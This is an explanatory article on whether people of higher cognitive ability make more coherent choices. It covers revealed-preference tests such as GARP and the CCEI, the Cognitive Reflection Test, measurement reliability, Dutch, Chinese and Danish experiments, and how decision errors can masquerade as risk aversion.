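# Cognitive ability and the coherence of human preferences

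## What coherent preferences and cognitive ability mean, and how each is measured

Economists and psychologists study whether people who score higher on tests of intelligence, reflection or numeracy also make more coherent choices. Cognitive ability is performance on the reasoning, memory and verbal tasks used in intelligence tests. Scores on these tasks correlate with one another. Preferences are coherent if they satisfy certain formal conditions, whatever their content. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and tea to water has coherent preferences, and so does someone with the reverse ranking.

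The consistency of a person's choices is an imperfect guide to whether their preferences are sensible. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) discusses an experiment in which people divide points between two accounts, knowing that a computer will pay out one of them, each with an equal chance. A man who always puts every point into the first account, even when the second offers more points for the same outlay, gives up money for nothing, but his choices are all consistent with caring only about the first account. A woman who balances risk and return sensibly but sometimes misreads a number or slips with the mouse will make contradictory choices even though her preferences are coherent.

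Researchers observe choices and infer preferences from them. Choice consistency is the degree to which a person's observed choices could all come from one stable ranking of the options. Decision noise is random variation in choices that does not come from the person's preferences. If people with higher cognitive ability choose more consistently, they may only be making fewer random errors, or their preferences may be more coherent. If they take more risks or wait longer for money, they may simply have different tastes that are no more coherent than anyone else's. People discussing the subject often treat these three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence.

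### Transitivity, GARP and the CCEI

The most basic condition of coherence is transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The usual argument for it is that a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little each time to swap C for B, B for A, and then A for C. She ends up with what she started with and less money. Economists usually add completeness, which requires that a person can compare any two options (indifference counts as a comparison), and call preferences that meet both conditions an ordering.

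Many experiments use budgets to test for an ordering. When a shopper buys one bundle of goods although another cost no more, she reveals that she likes her purchase at least as much. If the other bundle was strictly cheaper, she reveals a strict preference, because she could have bought it and had money left over. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if a chain of purchases reveals that x is at least as good as y, no purchase reveals that y is strictly better than x. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function explains them all. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) gives a proof. A utility function gives each bundle a number, higher for bundles the person likes more. A well-behaved one is continuous and gives a higher number to more of the goods. Without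 the requirement that more is better, any set of purchases would count as coherent, because a person indifferent between all bundles might have bought anything.

Suppose a shopper has 100 to spend on two goods. When the first good costs 1 per unit and the second costs 2, she buys 10 units of the first and 45 of the second. When the prices are swapped, she buys 45 units of the first and 10 of the second.

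| | Cost of (10, 45) | Cost of (45, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| At prices (1, 2) | 100 (her purchase) | 65 |
| At prices (2, 1) | 65 | 100 (her purchase) |

At prices (1, 2), she bought (10, 45) although (45, 10) would have cost 35 less, so she must strictly prefer (10, 45). At prices (2, 1), she bought (45, 10) although (10, 45) would have cost 35 less, so she must strictly prefer (45, 10). No ranking of the bundles is consistent with both preferences. A trader could exploit her by buying each bundle where it costs 65 and selling it to her where it costs 100, making a profit of 70 on her total spending of 200.

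The Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI) measures how serious such a contradiction is. To calculate it, researchers shrink every budget to a fraction e of its size and count a purchase as revealing a preference only over bundles that the smaller budget could still buy. The CCEI is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. For this shopper, the contradiction remains at any e above 0.65, because she could still buy either rejected bundle with money to spare. At 0.65, her budget of 65 only just covers either one, so both strict preferences disappear and her CCEI is 0.65. Removing one of the two preferences is enough to remove the contradiction, so when the rejected bundles have different costs, the more expensive one determines the CCEI. If they had cost 50 and 80, the CCEI would have been 0.80.

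Researchers need an index of this kind because hardly anyone passes the exact test over a long series of budgets, so a pass-or-fail result is correct but of little use. In the experiment reported in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* (2019), no subject satisfied GARP. The median number of violations was 59, compared with about 4,570 for 25,000 simulated people choosing at random, and the subjects' median CCEI was about 0.96.

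The meaning of a particular score is less clear. Many economists read a CCEI of 0.80 as a person wasting 20 percent of her money. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies some benefit she could have got for less money, and that this benefit cannot be utility, because no utility function fits her choices. The 20 percent figure is also wrong if the benefit is the bundles themselves. In the example where the rejected bundles cost 50 and 80, buying each bundle at the other's prices would have cost 130 instead of 200, a saving of 35 percent. The score supports only the narrower claim that, for some utility function, no bundle costing over 20 percent less than the one she chose would have been better.

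The index also reflects only the worst contradiction. Echenique imagines Alice, who follows one preference in nine periods out of ten and a very different one in the tenth, and Bob, who switches between the same two preferences every period. Both have a CCEI of 0.80. The Houtman–Maks index, which is the largest share of a person's choices that are free of contradiction, is 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob. The CCEI can also equal 1 when choices violate GARP, because if a rejected bundle cost exactly the whole budget, the slightest shrinkage of the budget puts it out of reach. Murphy and Banerjee (2014), in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*, found that such cases made up most of the violations in three of the four studies they reviewed.

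Researchers cannot tell from a low score alone what caused it. Choi and colleagues list calculation mistakes, slips of the hand, rules of thumb that people adopt because working out the best choice is laborious, and preferences that shift with something the experimenter cannot see, such as a changing point of comparison. A high score can also mislead, because a person may follow a simple rule to cope with a complicated task and so make consistent choices that don't express what she really wants.

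### Four standards of good choice

Internal consistency, which GARP tests, is the weakest requirement on preferences. Any stable ranking satisfies it, even that of someone who cares only about the first account, but such a person can still violate stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level and a better chance of reaching some. Suppose one of two accounts will pay, with equal chances, and a budget offers up to 50 points in the first or up to 100 in the second. Putting everything in the first account gives an even chance of 50 points or nothing, while putting everything in the second gives an even chance of 100 or nothing. Nobody who likes money has a reason to choose the first gamble, whatever their attitude to risk, so researchers generally treat a dominated choice as a mistake.

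Expected utility theory sets a stricter standard, under which a coherent person ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. The theory allows her to dislike risk as a matter of taste. If her utility is the square root of the money, a sure $36 has a utility of 6 and an even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 5, so she takes the $36 even though the gamble pays $50 on average.

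The theory adds the independence axiom to ordering and dominance. Under this axiom, a person who prefers gamble A to gamble B must also prefer a coin toss that yields A or some third gamble C to a coin toss that yields B or C. The same holds for any other odds, provided they are the same on both sides. The reasoning is that she gets C either way when the coin lands on C, so only the comparison of A with B can matter. Many people break this rule in the pattern that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, and theorists have disputed ever since whether they are wrong to do so.

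In *Ever Since Allais* (2025), Dembo, Kariv and colleagues measured all three standards on one scale. Each subject made 50 choices, dividing a budget among three accounts, one of which would pay out. Using three accounts allowed for cycles such as A over B, B over C and C over A in which no two choices directly contradict each other. With only two accounts, every violation of GARP includes a direct contradiction between two choices. The economists then calculated how far they had to shrink the budgets for the choices to fit any utility function, one that respects dominance, and one of the expected-utility form. Of the subjects, 63.1 percent scored above 0.95 for basic consistency, 28.0 percent once dominance was required, and 16.1 percent under expected utility.

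Most of the loss of consistency thus arises before independence is imposed. For 85.1 percent of subjects, the gap between perfect consistency and a ranking that respects dominance was wider than the further gap to expected utility. This casts doubt on the many experiments that use a few pairs of gambles to test independence, on the assumption that their subjects meet the more basic conditions. No one in the sample showed longer cycles without direct contradictions, the pattern expected from a person with settled but intransitive preferences.

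Psychologists more often count named biases. For example, a person shows a framing effect if she accepts an operation when the surgeon quotes the survival rate but refuses it when he quotes the equivalent death rate. Some of these biases make preferences incoherent, but others are errors of logic or probability in a person's beliefs, and she could make them even if she ranked her options perfectly coherently. Coherence also differs from accuracy about the world, since a forecaster can be coherent and still wrong. Campitelli and Labollita (2010), in *Correlations of cognitive reflection with judgments and choices*, call this accuracy correspondence and tested it with tasks such as predicting chess players' ratings.

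### Intelligence tests and the Cognitive Reflection Test

Psychologists have measured cognitive ability for over a century, and there is far more agreement on how to measure it than on how to measure coherent preferences. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test from the 1930s, shows patterns with a piece missing. In the advanced version, each item is a three-by-three grid of shapes with the bottom right corner empty. The test-taker works out the grid's rule and picks the missing shape from eight candidates. *Various sources of distraction during analogical reasoning* allowed 40 minutes for 36 such items. The matrices require no vocabulary and little schooling. *The Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices in Healthy Children* (2020) pairs them with a companion test, the Mill Hill Vocabulary Scales, which draws on what a person already knows.

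The two tests correspond to a distinction that the psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced in 1943. Fluid ability is the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallized ability is the use of knowledge and skills already learned. The two are closely related. *Towards the Validation of Executive Functioning Assessments* reports a correlation of 0.73 between Raven's matrices and a vocabulary test in a clinical sample. Similar results led Charles Spearman, early in the twentieth century, to propose a general factor, or g, a statistical summary of the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. This factor typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on any given test, but psychologists still know little about what produces it. An IQ is a total score over several tests, scaled so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people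 fall between 85 and 115.

Many studies of decision-making use a much shorter test, the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Frederick (2005) introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*. It has three puzzles whose first, intuitive answer is wrong. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people think at once of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. In another puzzle, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. How long do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets? The answer is 5 minutes, though 100 is tempting. In the third, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48. When did it cover half the lake? The answer is day 47, though day 24 is tempting.

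Frederick had good evidence that the wrong answers come to mind first. People who got the bat-and-ball problem right had often written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out, but never the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of others would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent. People did much better on a version that brings no easy number to mind, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel.

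The puzzles are hard enough that scores vary widely. Of 3,428 respondents, mostly American students, 33 percent solved none and 17 percent solved all three. Average scores ranged from 0.57 at the University of Toledo to 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Scores correlated at 0.44 with the SAT, the college entrance examination, and at 0.43 with the Wonderlic, a 12-minute intelligence test for job applicants, so what the CRT measures only partly overlaps with general ability. Frederick used the test to predict patience and attitudes to risk. Psychologists still disagree about how much the score depends on reflection and how much on arithmetic.

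### Reading and correcting a correlation

A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two measures have no linear relationship. Squaring r gives the share of variance, a measure of how widely people differ, that the two have in common. A correlation of 0.2 between intelligence and consistency therefore means that they share 4 percent of their variance. The CRT's correlation of 0.44 with the SAT means that the two tests share 19 percent.

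Shared variance of four percent is almost no help in judging individuals. If both measures follow a bell curve, a person of above-average intelligence has about a 56 percent chance of above-average consistency, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. Differences between large groups can still be visible, since people 15 IQ points apart would differ on average by a fifth of a standard deviation in consistency. The figure doesn't show what causes the relationship, because education or income may raise both measures.

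Observed correlations tend to be too low because tests are imperfect. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects lasting differences between people; the rest is chance. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If an intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9 and a consistency score has a reliability of 0.5, the product is 0.45 and its square root is 0.67, so a true correlation of 0.30 will show up as 0.20. Dividing the observed correlation by 0.67 corrects for this and raises the shared variance from 4 percent to 9 percent. A narrow sample also weakens correlations. Students at selective universities resemble one another in ability, so Frederick thought his comparisons understated the differences in the general population.

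A reliability of 0.5 is realistic. *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues, 2022) examined eight datasets with over 1,600 participants and found that the CCEI had moderate to poor reliability throughout. When 97 people repeated a task after five months, reliability was 0.51. It was 0.503 in a large Dutch sample collected by Choi and colleagues, but that figure came from comparing two halves of a 25-choice test. The standard adjustment for doubling a test's length, 2r/(1 + r), raises it to 0.67, which would correct an observed correlation of 0.20 to 0.26 instead of 0.30. The adjustment is rough because it assumes that errors average out over a longer test, but the CCEI depends on the worst contradiction rather than an average.

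Reliability did not improve when Nitsch and colleagues let participants revise some of their choices, so they suspect that careless choosing is not the main reason it is low. Most people scored close to 1, which left few differences between them for the index to detect. Other measures of noise can be more reliable. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* reports a reliability of 0.80 for an estimate of how closely people's gambling choices followed their own valuations.

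*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of 1,055 Chinese supermarket customers in a budget experiment with two years of their meat and vegetable purchases. People who were more consistent in the experiment were no more consistent in the shop, on any of four indices. Among a further 302 customers, consistency correlated moderately across experimental tasks involving risk, sharing and food. A person's score in an experiment may therefore be some guide to how consistently they choose in similar experiments, but it is probably a poor guide to how consistently they shop.

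## A Dutch household panel: who makes consistent budget choices

The best-known study of who chooses consistently comes from the Netherlands. Choi and colleagues ran a budget experiment within the CentERpanel, an online survey of over 2,000 households that represent the Dutch-speaking population, and 1,182 adults completed the experiment. Panel members regularly report their income, education and wealth, so the economists could compare these with how consistently each person chose.

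In each of 25 rounds, a person saw a line on a graph and chose a position on it, which set how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. The computer drew the lines at random, so giving up a red point gained more blue points in some rounds than in others. After the last round, it picked one round and one account, with equal chances for blue and red, and the person received €0.25 for every point she had put in that account in that round. The instructions showed a line that offered, among other divisions, 20 blue points with 41 red or 55.4 blue with 17.6 red, so a person gained about three blue points for every two red points she gave up.

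The average CCEI was 0.881. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 people choosing at random, who averaged 0.659. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with about 5 percent of the simulated ones. Among the real participants, 22.8 percent were perfectly consistent, with no GARP violations, and 45.2 percent scored above 0.95, a threshold that the economist Hal Varian suggested for near consistency. An earlier group of 93 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, averaged 0.954, even though they made 50 choices each and so had more opportunities to contradict themselves.

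### Consistent choices that waste money

Someone who puts every point in the blue account gets a perfect CCEI score of 1, even though this violates stochastic dominance whenever red points are cheaper. The two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so for anyone who cares only about the money and the odds, 20 blue points and 41 red is the same gamble as 41 blue and 20 red. To detect such violations, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the two accounts and their prices swapped, and calculated the CCEI for all 50 choices together.

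Suppose a line runs from 50 blue points to 100 red points and the man takes the 50 blue points. The mirror line runs from 100 blue points to 50 red points, where his mirror choice is 50 red points. On each line, 50 points of the other color would have cost half his budget, so he reveals a strict preference for 50 blue points over 50 red on the original line and the opposite preference on the mirror line. The contradiction disappears only when his budgets shrink by half, so his score falls from 1 to 0.50.

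The method also detects milder errors. The example in the instructions, 20 blue points and 41 red, is a dominated choice because the same line offered 41 blue points and about 27 red. It gives an even chance of 20 or 41 points, when an even chance of about 27 or 41 was available. Together with its mirror image, that single choice would lower a person's score to 0.87. Any choice that puts fewer points in the cheaper account is dominated in the same way and also lowers the score.

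On this stricter test the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Little of the fall came from people who always favoured one account. Only 29 participants, or 2.5 percent, almost always chose the same end of the line, and if each of them had dropped from 1 to 0, the average would have fallen by just 0.025. Most of the loss came from people who divided their points in more ordinary ways but sometimes put fewer in the cheaper account. Dembo and colleagues later found that with three accounts, too, dominance accounted for most of the loss of consistency.

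### Education, income and age

Choi and colleagues estimated how much scores differed between groups of people who were otherwise alike in age, sex, education, income, occupation and household.

| Comparison | Difference in CCEI | Difference in stricter score |
|---|---|---|
| High education against low | +0.026 | +0.060 |
| Monthly household income of €5,000 or more against under €2,500 | +0.033 | +0.017* |
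| Women against men | −0.024 | −0.011* |
| Aged 65 or over against under 35 | −0.051 | −0.081 |

\* Too small to distinguish from chance.

These differences are small compared with the differences within each group. The standard deviation of the CCEI was about 0.13, so people with a college or university education were about a fifth of a standard deviation more consistent than people who had left school early. All the characteristics together explained only 7 percent of the variance in scores.

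The education gap more than doubles under the stricter test, while the income gap halves and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Education is thus more closely associated with avoiding dominated choices than with avoiding contradictions. Chen and colleagues found something similar when they gave their Chinese supermarket customers seven questions from Raven's matrices. Each extra correct answer was associated with an increase of 0.013 in a score that required dominance, but only 0.003 in the CCEI, an increase that could easily be due to chance. If ability mainly helps people see which gamble is better, a test of consistency alone will miss much of its effect.

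People who found the task difficult may have left early. Another 190 panel members logged in but quit, and 46 percent of them were 65 or over, compared with 20 percent of those who finished. Choi and colleagues tried to correct for this by using people's record of answering earlier questionnaires to predict who would take part. The estimates hardly changed, but the correction works only if that record is not itself related to consistency.

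The experiment also measured people's attitudes to risk separately from their consistency. People who dislike risk intensely divide their points equally, so they earn the same whichever account the computer picks, while people who don't mind risk put everything in the cheaper account. The share of points in the cheaper account correlated with the CCEI at only 0.113, so the more consistent people were not simply those more willing to take risks.

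### Consistency and household wealth

Choi and colleagues tested whether their score mattered outside the experiment by comparing it with household wealth. They considered this a demanding test because wealth results from many decisions over many years. They used the score of the person who handled each household's finances and excluded pensions from wealth. The main analysis covered 517 households whose financial decision-maker was at least 35.

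Among households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structure, those that scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had about 18 percent more wealth. Estimates ranged from 15 to 19 percent, depending on the sample and controls. The sample was small for a question of this kind, and the data are compatible with a difference of anywhere from a few percent to about a third. The main analysis used the logarithm of wealth, so it left out 74 households whose debts exceeded their assets. When the economists measured wealth in euros and included such households, the relationship was still large but just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

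Consistency might be correlated with something else that makes people richer. To check, Choi and colleagues added controls for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness and expectations of living to 80. None of them changed the estimated link between consistency and wealth much. Leaving out education raised the estimate only slightly, which suggests that unmeasured aspects of schooling don't explain the link either.

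These checks make some explanations less likely, but the study cannot show that making consistent choices increases wealth. The controls did not include inheritance. Wealth could also make people's choices more consistent, since people with more money have more practice dividing it between investments, which is similar to the task in the experiment.

Housing accounted for part of the relationship. People who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency were 4.7 percentage points more likely to own a home, in a sample where 69 percent did. Dutch tax law heavily favoured owners, who could deduct mortgage interest and paid little tax on the value of the house, so buying was often a good financial decision. Choi and colleagues interpreted the pattern as a sign that more consistent people make better financial decisions. More consistent people also kept somewhat less of their wealth in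 current and savings accounts, which earn little.

Adding the stricter score to an analysis that already included the basic CCEI did not improve the prediction of wealth. This fits poorly with the view that both scores measure decision quality, because respecting dominance is surely part of deciding well. Choi and colleagues suggest that the stricter score is a noisier measure of the same ability. The two scores correlated at 0.645, which makes their effects hard to separate in a sample of 517, and the estimate for the stricter score was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect.

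### The link with cognitive reflection

The panel had no full intelligence test. Some members had taken a short version of Raven's matrices, but their answers varied so little that Choi and colleagues left it out. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test instead, which 467 participants had taken. Its correlation with the CCEI was 0.193, so the two shared just under 4 percent of their variance.

Consistency and the CRT each seemed to predict some differences in wealth that the other did not. A one-standard-deviation increase in consistency was associated with about 18 percent more wealth, or about 16 percent once the economists added the CRT to their analysis. One more correct answer on the CRT was associated with about 12 percent more wealth, although this estimate was only weakly significant. The comparison puts the CRT at a disadvantage because many households had no score and the economists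 filled in the average for them.

The correlation of 0.193 looks small, but the CCEI correlated no more strongly with another measure of erratic choice. In a separate experiment, von Gaudecker and colleagues asked panel members to choose between gambles in pairs and estimated how often each person chose at random. Among the 624 people who took part in both experiments, the correlation between that estimate and the CCEI was only 0.178. Different tests of consistency may measure rather different things, or measure the same thing imprecisely.

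Unreliable measurement lowers the correlation with the CRT. Nitsch and colleagues found a reliability of 0.503 for half the Dutch test, which the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts to about 0.67 for the full test. The square root of 0.67 is about 0.82, so the correlation between the CRT and a perfectly reliable consistency score would be 0.193 / 0.82, or about 0.24. The CRT is also unreliable, since scores on a three-question test depend heavily on luck and on whether someone has seen the puzzles before. Choi and colleagues do not report its reliability. If it were 0.8, the corrected correlation would be 0.26, and if it were 0.6, it would be 0.30.

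Sampling error matters more than the choice between these figures. With 467 people, the uncorrected correlation could plausibly lie between 0.10 and 0.28. The corrected range, assuming a CRT reliability of 0.6, is 0.16 to 0.44. Even at 0.44, reflection and consistency would share only about a fifth of their variance. More reflective people are probably somewhat more consistent, but the two traits are far from identical, even after allowing for unreliable tests.

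The half-test figure of 0.503 is also the highest Nitsch and colleagues found for the CCEI in five published datasets, where the lowest was 0.183. The panel's diversity may have helped, because a test separates people more easily when they differ more. The Houtman–Maks index had a reliability of only 0.158 in the same Dutch data.

How an experimenter presents the choices also affects who scores well. In two experiments of their own, Nitsch and colleagues asked people to imagine sharing money with their best friend and presented the budgets as a line on a graph, a slider and a menu of five options. Agreement between a person's scores on the three versions ranged from 0.07 to 0.41. Across their data, a person's score predicted their next one about half as accurately as the average score did. Most people score close to the average, so much of the difference between two people is probably luck.

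The test's low reliability is a good reason not to use it to judge one person, but it does less harm to comparisons between large groups, because random errors tend to cancel out. If the reliability of 0.67 is right, one standard deviation more of true consistency would be associated with roughly 22 percent more wealth instead of 18, so noise in the score is no reason to dismiss the wealth finding.

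### From the experiment to the supermarket

The score would be more useful if it measured a skill that people also use in daily life. The most direct evidence against this comes from Chen and colleagues, who compared 1,055 people's choices in an experiment and in a supermarket and found no correlation. Each customer made 22 choices between two accounts, much like those in the Dutch study. The economists then added up each customer's monthly purchases of meat and vegetables, which gave them 24 budgets per customer to test for contradictions. Average scores were nevertheless almost the same in the two settings, at 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket.

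Consistency is hard to measure from shopping records. Shoppers aren't given a monthly budget for meat and vegetables, so the economists had to infer one from what each shopper spent. Tastes also change in ways that look inconsistent. Customers' preferences in spring differed from those in autumn and winter, and their choices among discounted goods differed from their other purchases. Chen and colleagues checked how many people they could distinguish from someone who spread the same spending patterns over the budgets at random. They could distinguish 77 percent of people in the experiment but only 23 percent in the shop.

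Supermarket scores were also unstable. For another 938 customers with four years of records, scores from one pair of years correlated with scores from the other pair at between 0.11 and 0.19. If the reliability of a two-year supermarket score is 0.15 and that of the experimental score is 0.6, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.15, which a sample of 1,055 would almost certainly reveal. A true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.06 and could easily go unnoticed. The missing correlation therefore counts heavily against a strong general skill of consistent choice, but a weak one remains possible.

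People who were consistent in one experiment tended to be consistent in others. Among the 302 customers who completed three tasks, consistency scores for choices about risk correlated at 0.41 with those for sharing money and at 0.31 with those for choosing food. Chen and colleagues also calculated a correlation of 0.51 between consistency in decisions about risk and in decisions about time, using data from a schooling trial in Malawi. Some of the correlation between tasks may reflect skill with the experimenters' graphs and menus. For instance, people who chose near the middle of the menu in the risk task were more than twice as likely as others to do so in the sharing task.

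Customers who shopped more often were more consistent in the shop, while their scores on Raven's matrices made no difference there. Experience also seemed to help in the experiment, where average consistency rose from 0.967 in the first half of the choices to 0.981 in the second. Chen and colleagues suggest that buying dinner is a routine, whereas dividing tokens between two accounts is a new problem that people must work out as they go. An experiment would then favour people who understand unfamiliar tasks quickly, an ability close to what intelligence tests measure.

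### Does the score measure rationality?

Even a perfectly reliable score might not measure how well people decide. Caliari (2026), in *On the relation between rationality and consistency*, argues that earlier correlations between consistency and ability may come from other properties of people's choices. Budget experiments are open to this objection, because GARP tests consistency together with the assumption that people want more of both goods. If people with higher ability are more likely to fit that assumption, they will get higher scores even if they are no more consistent.

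Caliari designed an experiment to isolate consistency, using the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. Under this axiom, a person who chooses x when y is available must not choose y on another occasion when x is available. Less sophisticated people often chose consistently because they followed simple rules, while more sophisticated people sometimes appeared inconsistent because they randomized on purpose. The overall correlation between consistency and ability was ambiguous. Caliari's earlier working paper, *Rationality is not consistency*, also found no evidence that consistency alone indicates decision-making ability.

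For example, a diner who always orders the cheapest dish chooses consistently, even if he would enjoy another dish far more. Another diner, who likes the fish and the chicken equally, may toss a coin each time and will eventually have chosen each over the other. She loses nothing by this, and she may have thought about the menu more carefully than he did.

But not every simple rule produces consistent choices. *Measurements of Rationality* compared people who used different strategies for choosing between options with several features. Those who looked for an option that was good enough were as transitive as people who weighed everything. Among those who considered only part of the information, only 40 percent satisfied transitivity. Both groups did poorly on the CRT, so whether less reflective people look consistent may depend on which shortcuts they use.

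Choi and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They call consistency necessary for good decisions but not sufficient, and give the example of the man who always picks the blue account. Their view therefore allows for people who follow a crude rule perfectly. People who randomize deliberately are a more serious problem for it, because their inconsistency does not come from a failure to decide well.

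This objection applies less to budget experiments, because GARP allows indifference. A person who picks at random among the divisions she likes best on each line will still score 1. Her score falls only if she sometimes picks a division she likes less than another available one. Some people may have reasons for doing even that, such as curiosity or a wish for variety, but the usual defence of randomizing, that it leaves the person no worse off, no longer applies.

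A defender can also point to a replication in which Bayle found that people regarded their own violations of transitivity as mistakes. Bayle found no such evidence for violations of stochastic dominance, perhaps because the rule is harder to recognise. The results give some support for consistency as a standard that people accept, but less support for the stricter score, which has the clearer claim to measure error.

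Researchers also disagree about whether inconsistency does any harm. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argue that there is little evidence that it harms people, or that they would fail to learn from the harm if it did. The correlation between consistency and wealth in the Dutch panel is the most obvious counterevidence, but it is only suggestive because it doesn't show that inconsistent choices caused losses. Credit and investment records give more direct evidence of costly mistakes because researchers can see people passing up money, but they usually lack a measure of GARP consistency.

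A recent experiment shows more precisely how a high score might help. Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026), in *Rationality and Cooperation*, gave people 12 of Raven's matrices and 25 budget choices, and scored the choices with the stricter test. They then sorted people into four groups by consistency and had the members of each group play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one another. In each round, a player earns more by defecting whatever her partner does, but two players earn 48 points each if both cooperate and 25 each if both defect. Because the game may continue after any round, players can reward cooperation and punish defection.

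The most consistent group cooperated more and earned more. More intelligent players also cooperated more, but intelligence and consistency were only mildly correlated and seemed to help in different ways. More consistent players made fewer mistakes in carrying out their strategies, such as defecting when the strategy called for cooperation, while more intelligent players adjusted better to what their partners did. The result supports the defenders' claim that the consistency score measures something useful that an intelligence test misses. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues describe it as the discipline to carry out a decision. If so, the score would mainly measure decision noise, and people who make fewer mistakes need not have more coherent preferences.

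## Two price lists in Denmark: are less able people more averse to risk?

Random mistakes can also look like preferences. Dohmen, Falk, Huffman and Sunde (2010) reported that, in a representative sample of German adults, people with higher cognitive ability took more risks and were more patient. *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment* (Burks et al., 2009) had found the same among 1,000 trainee truck drivers. Several other experiments had similar results, and many economists came to believe that less able people dislike risk more.

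Dohmen and colleagues measured attitudes to risk with a price list, a table of paired options in which one side improves row by row. In each of the 20 rows, people chose between a sure payment and a gamble with an even chance of €300 or nothing. The sure payment rose by €10 a row, from zero to €190. The gamble pays €150 on average, so someone who doesn't mind risk takes it until the sure payment reaches €150, in row 16. Someone who switches earlier, for example at €100, is more averse to risk.

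Suppose a person decides every row by tossing a coin. She takes the sure payment about ten times, while someone who doesn't mind risk takes it four or five times. She therefore looks averse to risk, although her choices express no preference, as Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*. If less able people make more mistakes, they will look more averse to risk on this list even if ability is unrelated to how much people dislike risk.

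### The same people, opposite results

Andersson, Holm and colleagues tested this explanation in *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability* (2016) by giving the same people two price lists on which mistakes would have opposite effects. Statistics Denmark invited a random sample of adults aged 18 to 80. In their 2013 working paper, Andersson and colleagues report that 2,334 people, about 11 percent of those invited, completed the first list online in May 2008, and 1,396 of them completed the second in June 2009.

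Each row offered two gambles, and each gamble paid one of two prizes with equal chances. The safer gamble paid the same prizes in every row, 30 or 50 Danish crowns in the 2008 list and 25 or 45 in the 2009 list. The riskier gamble paid either 5 crowns or a larger prize that grew from row to row. A computer picked one row at random and paid out the gamble the person had chosen in that row.

Ann and Beth are two hypothetical people who both value a prize of x crowns at x to the power 0.7. This makes them mildly averse to risk, slightly more so than the average Dane in the study. Ann never makes a mistake. In row 3 of the 2008 list, the safer gamble has an expected utility of 13.14 and the riskier one 12.29, so she chooses the safer one. In row 4, the riskier gamble's expected utility rises to 13.21, so she switches to it. The table shows her choices on both lists.

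| Row | Larger risky prize, 2008 | Ann's choice, 2008 | Larger risky prize, 2009 | Ann's choice, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | safer | 40 | safer |
| 2 | 70 | safer | 50 | safer |
| 3 | 80 | safer | 55 | safer |
| 4 | 90 | riskier | 60 | safer |
| 5 | 100 | riskier | 65 | safer |
| 6 | 110 | riskier | 70 | safer |
| 7 | 120 | riskier | 75 | safer |
| 8 | 140 | riskier | 95 | riskier |
| 9 | 170 | riskier | 135 | riskier |
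| 10 | 220 | riskier | 215 | riskier |

Beth has the same preferences as Ann, but in each row she has a 0.1 probability of picking the gamble she likes less. On the 2008 list, Ann makes three safe choices and seven risky ones. Beth's errors turn an average of 0.3 safe choices into risky ones and 0.7 risky choices into safe ones, so she averages 3 − 0.3 + 0.7 = 3.4 safe choices. On the 2009 list, Ann makes seven safe choices and Beth averages 7 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 6.6. An economist who counts safe choices will conclude that Beth is more averse to risk than Ann on the 2008 list and less averse on the 2009 list.

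Suppose a person would make s safe choices out of ten without errors. If they flip each choice with probability p, they will make s + p(10 − 2s) safe choices on average, so errors pull the average towards five. This makes people look more risk averse than they are if their true switch from safe to risky choices comes early in the list, and less risk averse if it comes late.

The Danish results followed this pattern. To measure ability, Andersson and colleagues gave people ten minutes to solve 20 puzzles similar to Raven's matrices. The correlation between ability and the number of safe choices was −0.073 on the 2008 list and 0.114 on the 2009 list, and both are very unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups differed because fewer people took part in 2009 and the economists left out anyone who chose the same side in every row. But among the 905 people in both groups, the correlations were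 −0.120 and 0.084. Measuring ability with the Cognitive Reflection Test led to the same conclusions.

The fitted lines behind these correlations predict that someone who solved none of the puzzles would make 4.8 safe choices in 2008 and 5.0 in 2009, almost exactly the five expected from coin tosses. For someone who solved 15, they predict 4.1 and 5.9. A person with stable preferences should make different numbers of safe choices on the two lists, and this difference is much larger among abler people. Education was also related to safe choices in opposite directions on the two lists, so studies that link schooling to a taste for risk may have the same problem.

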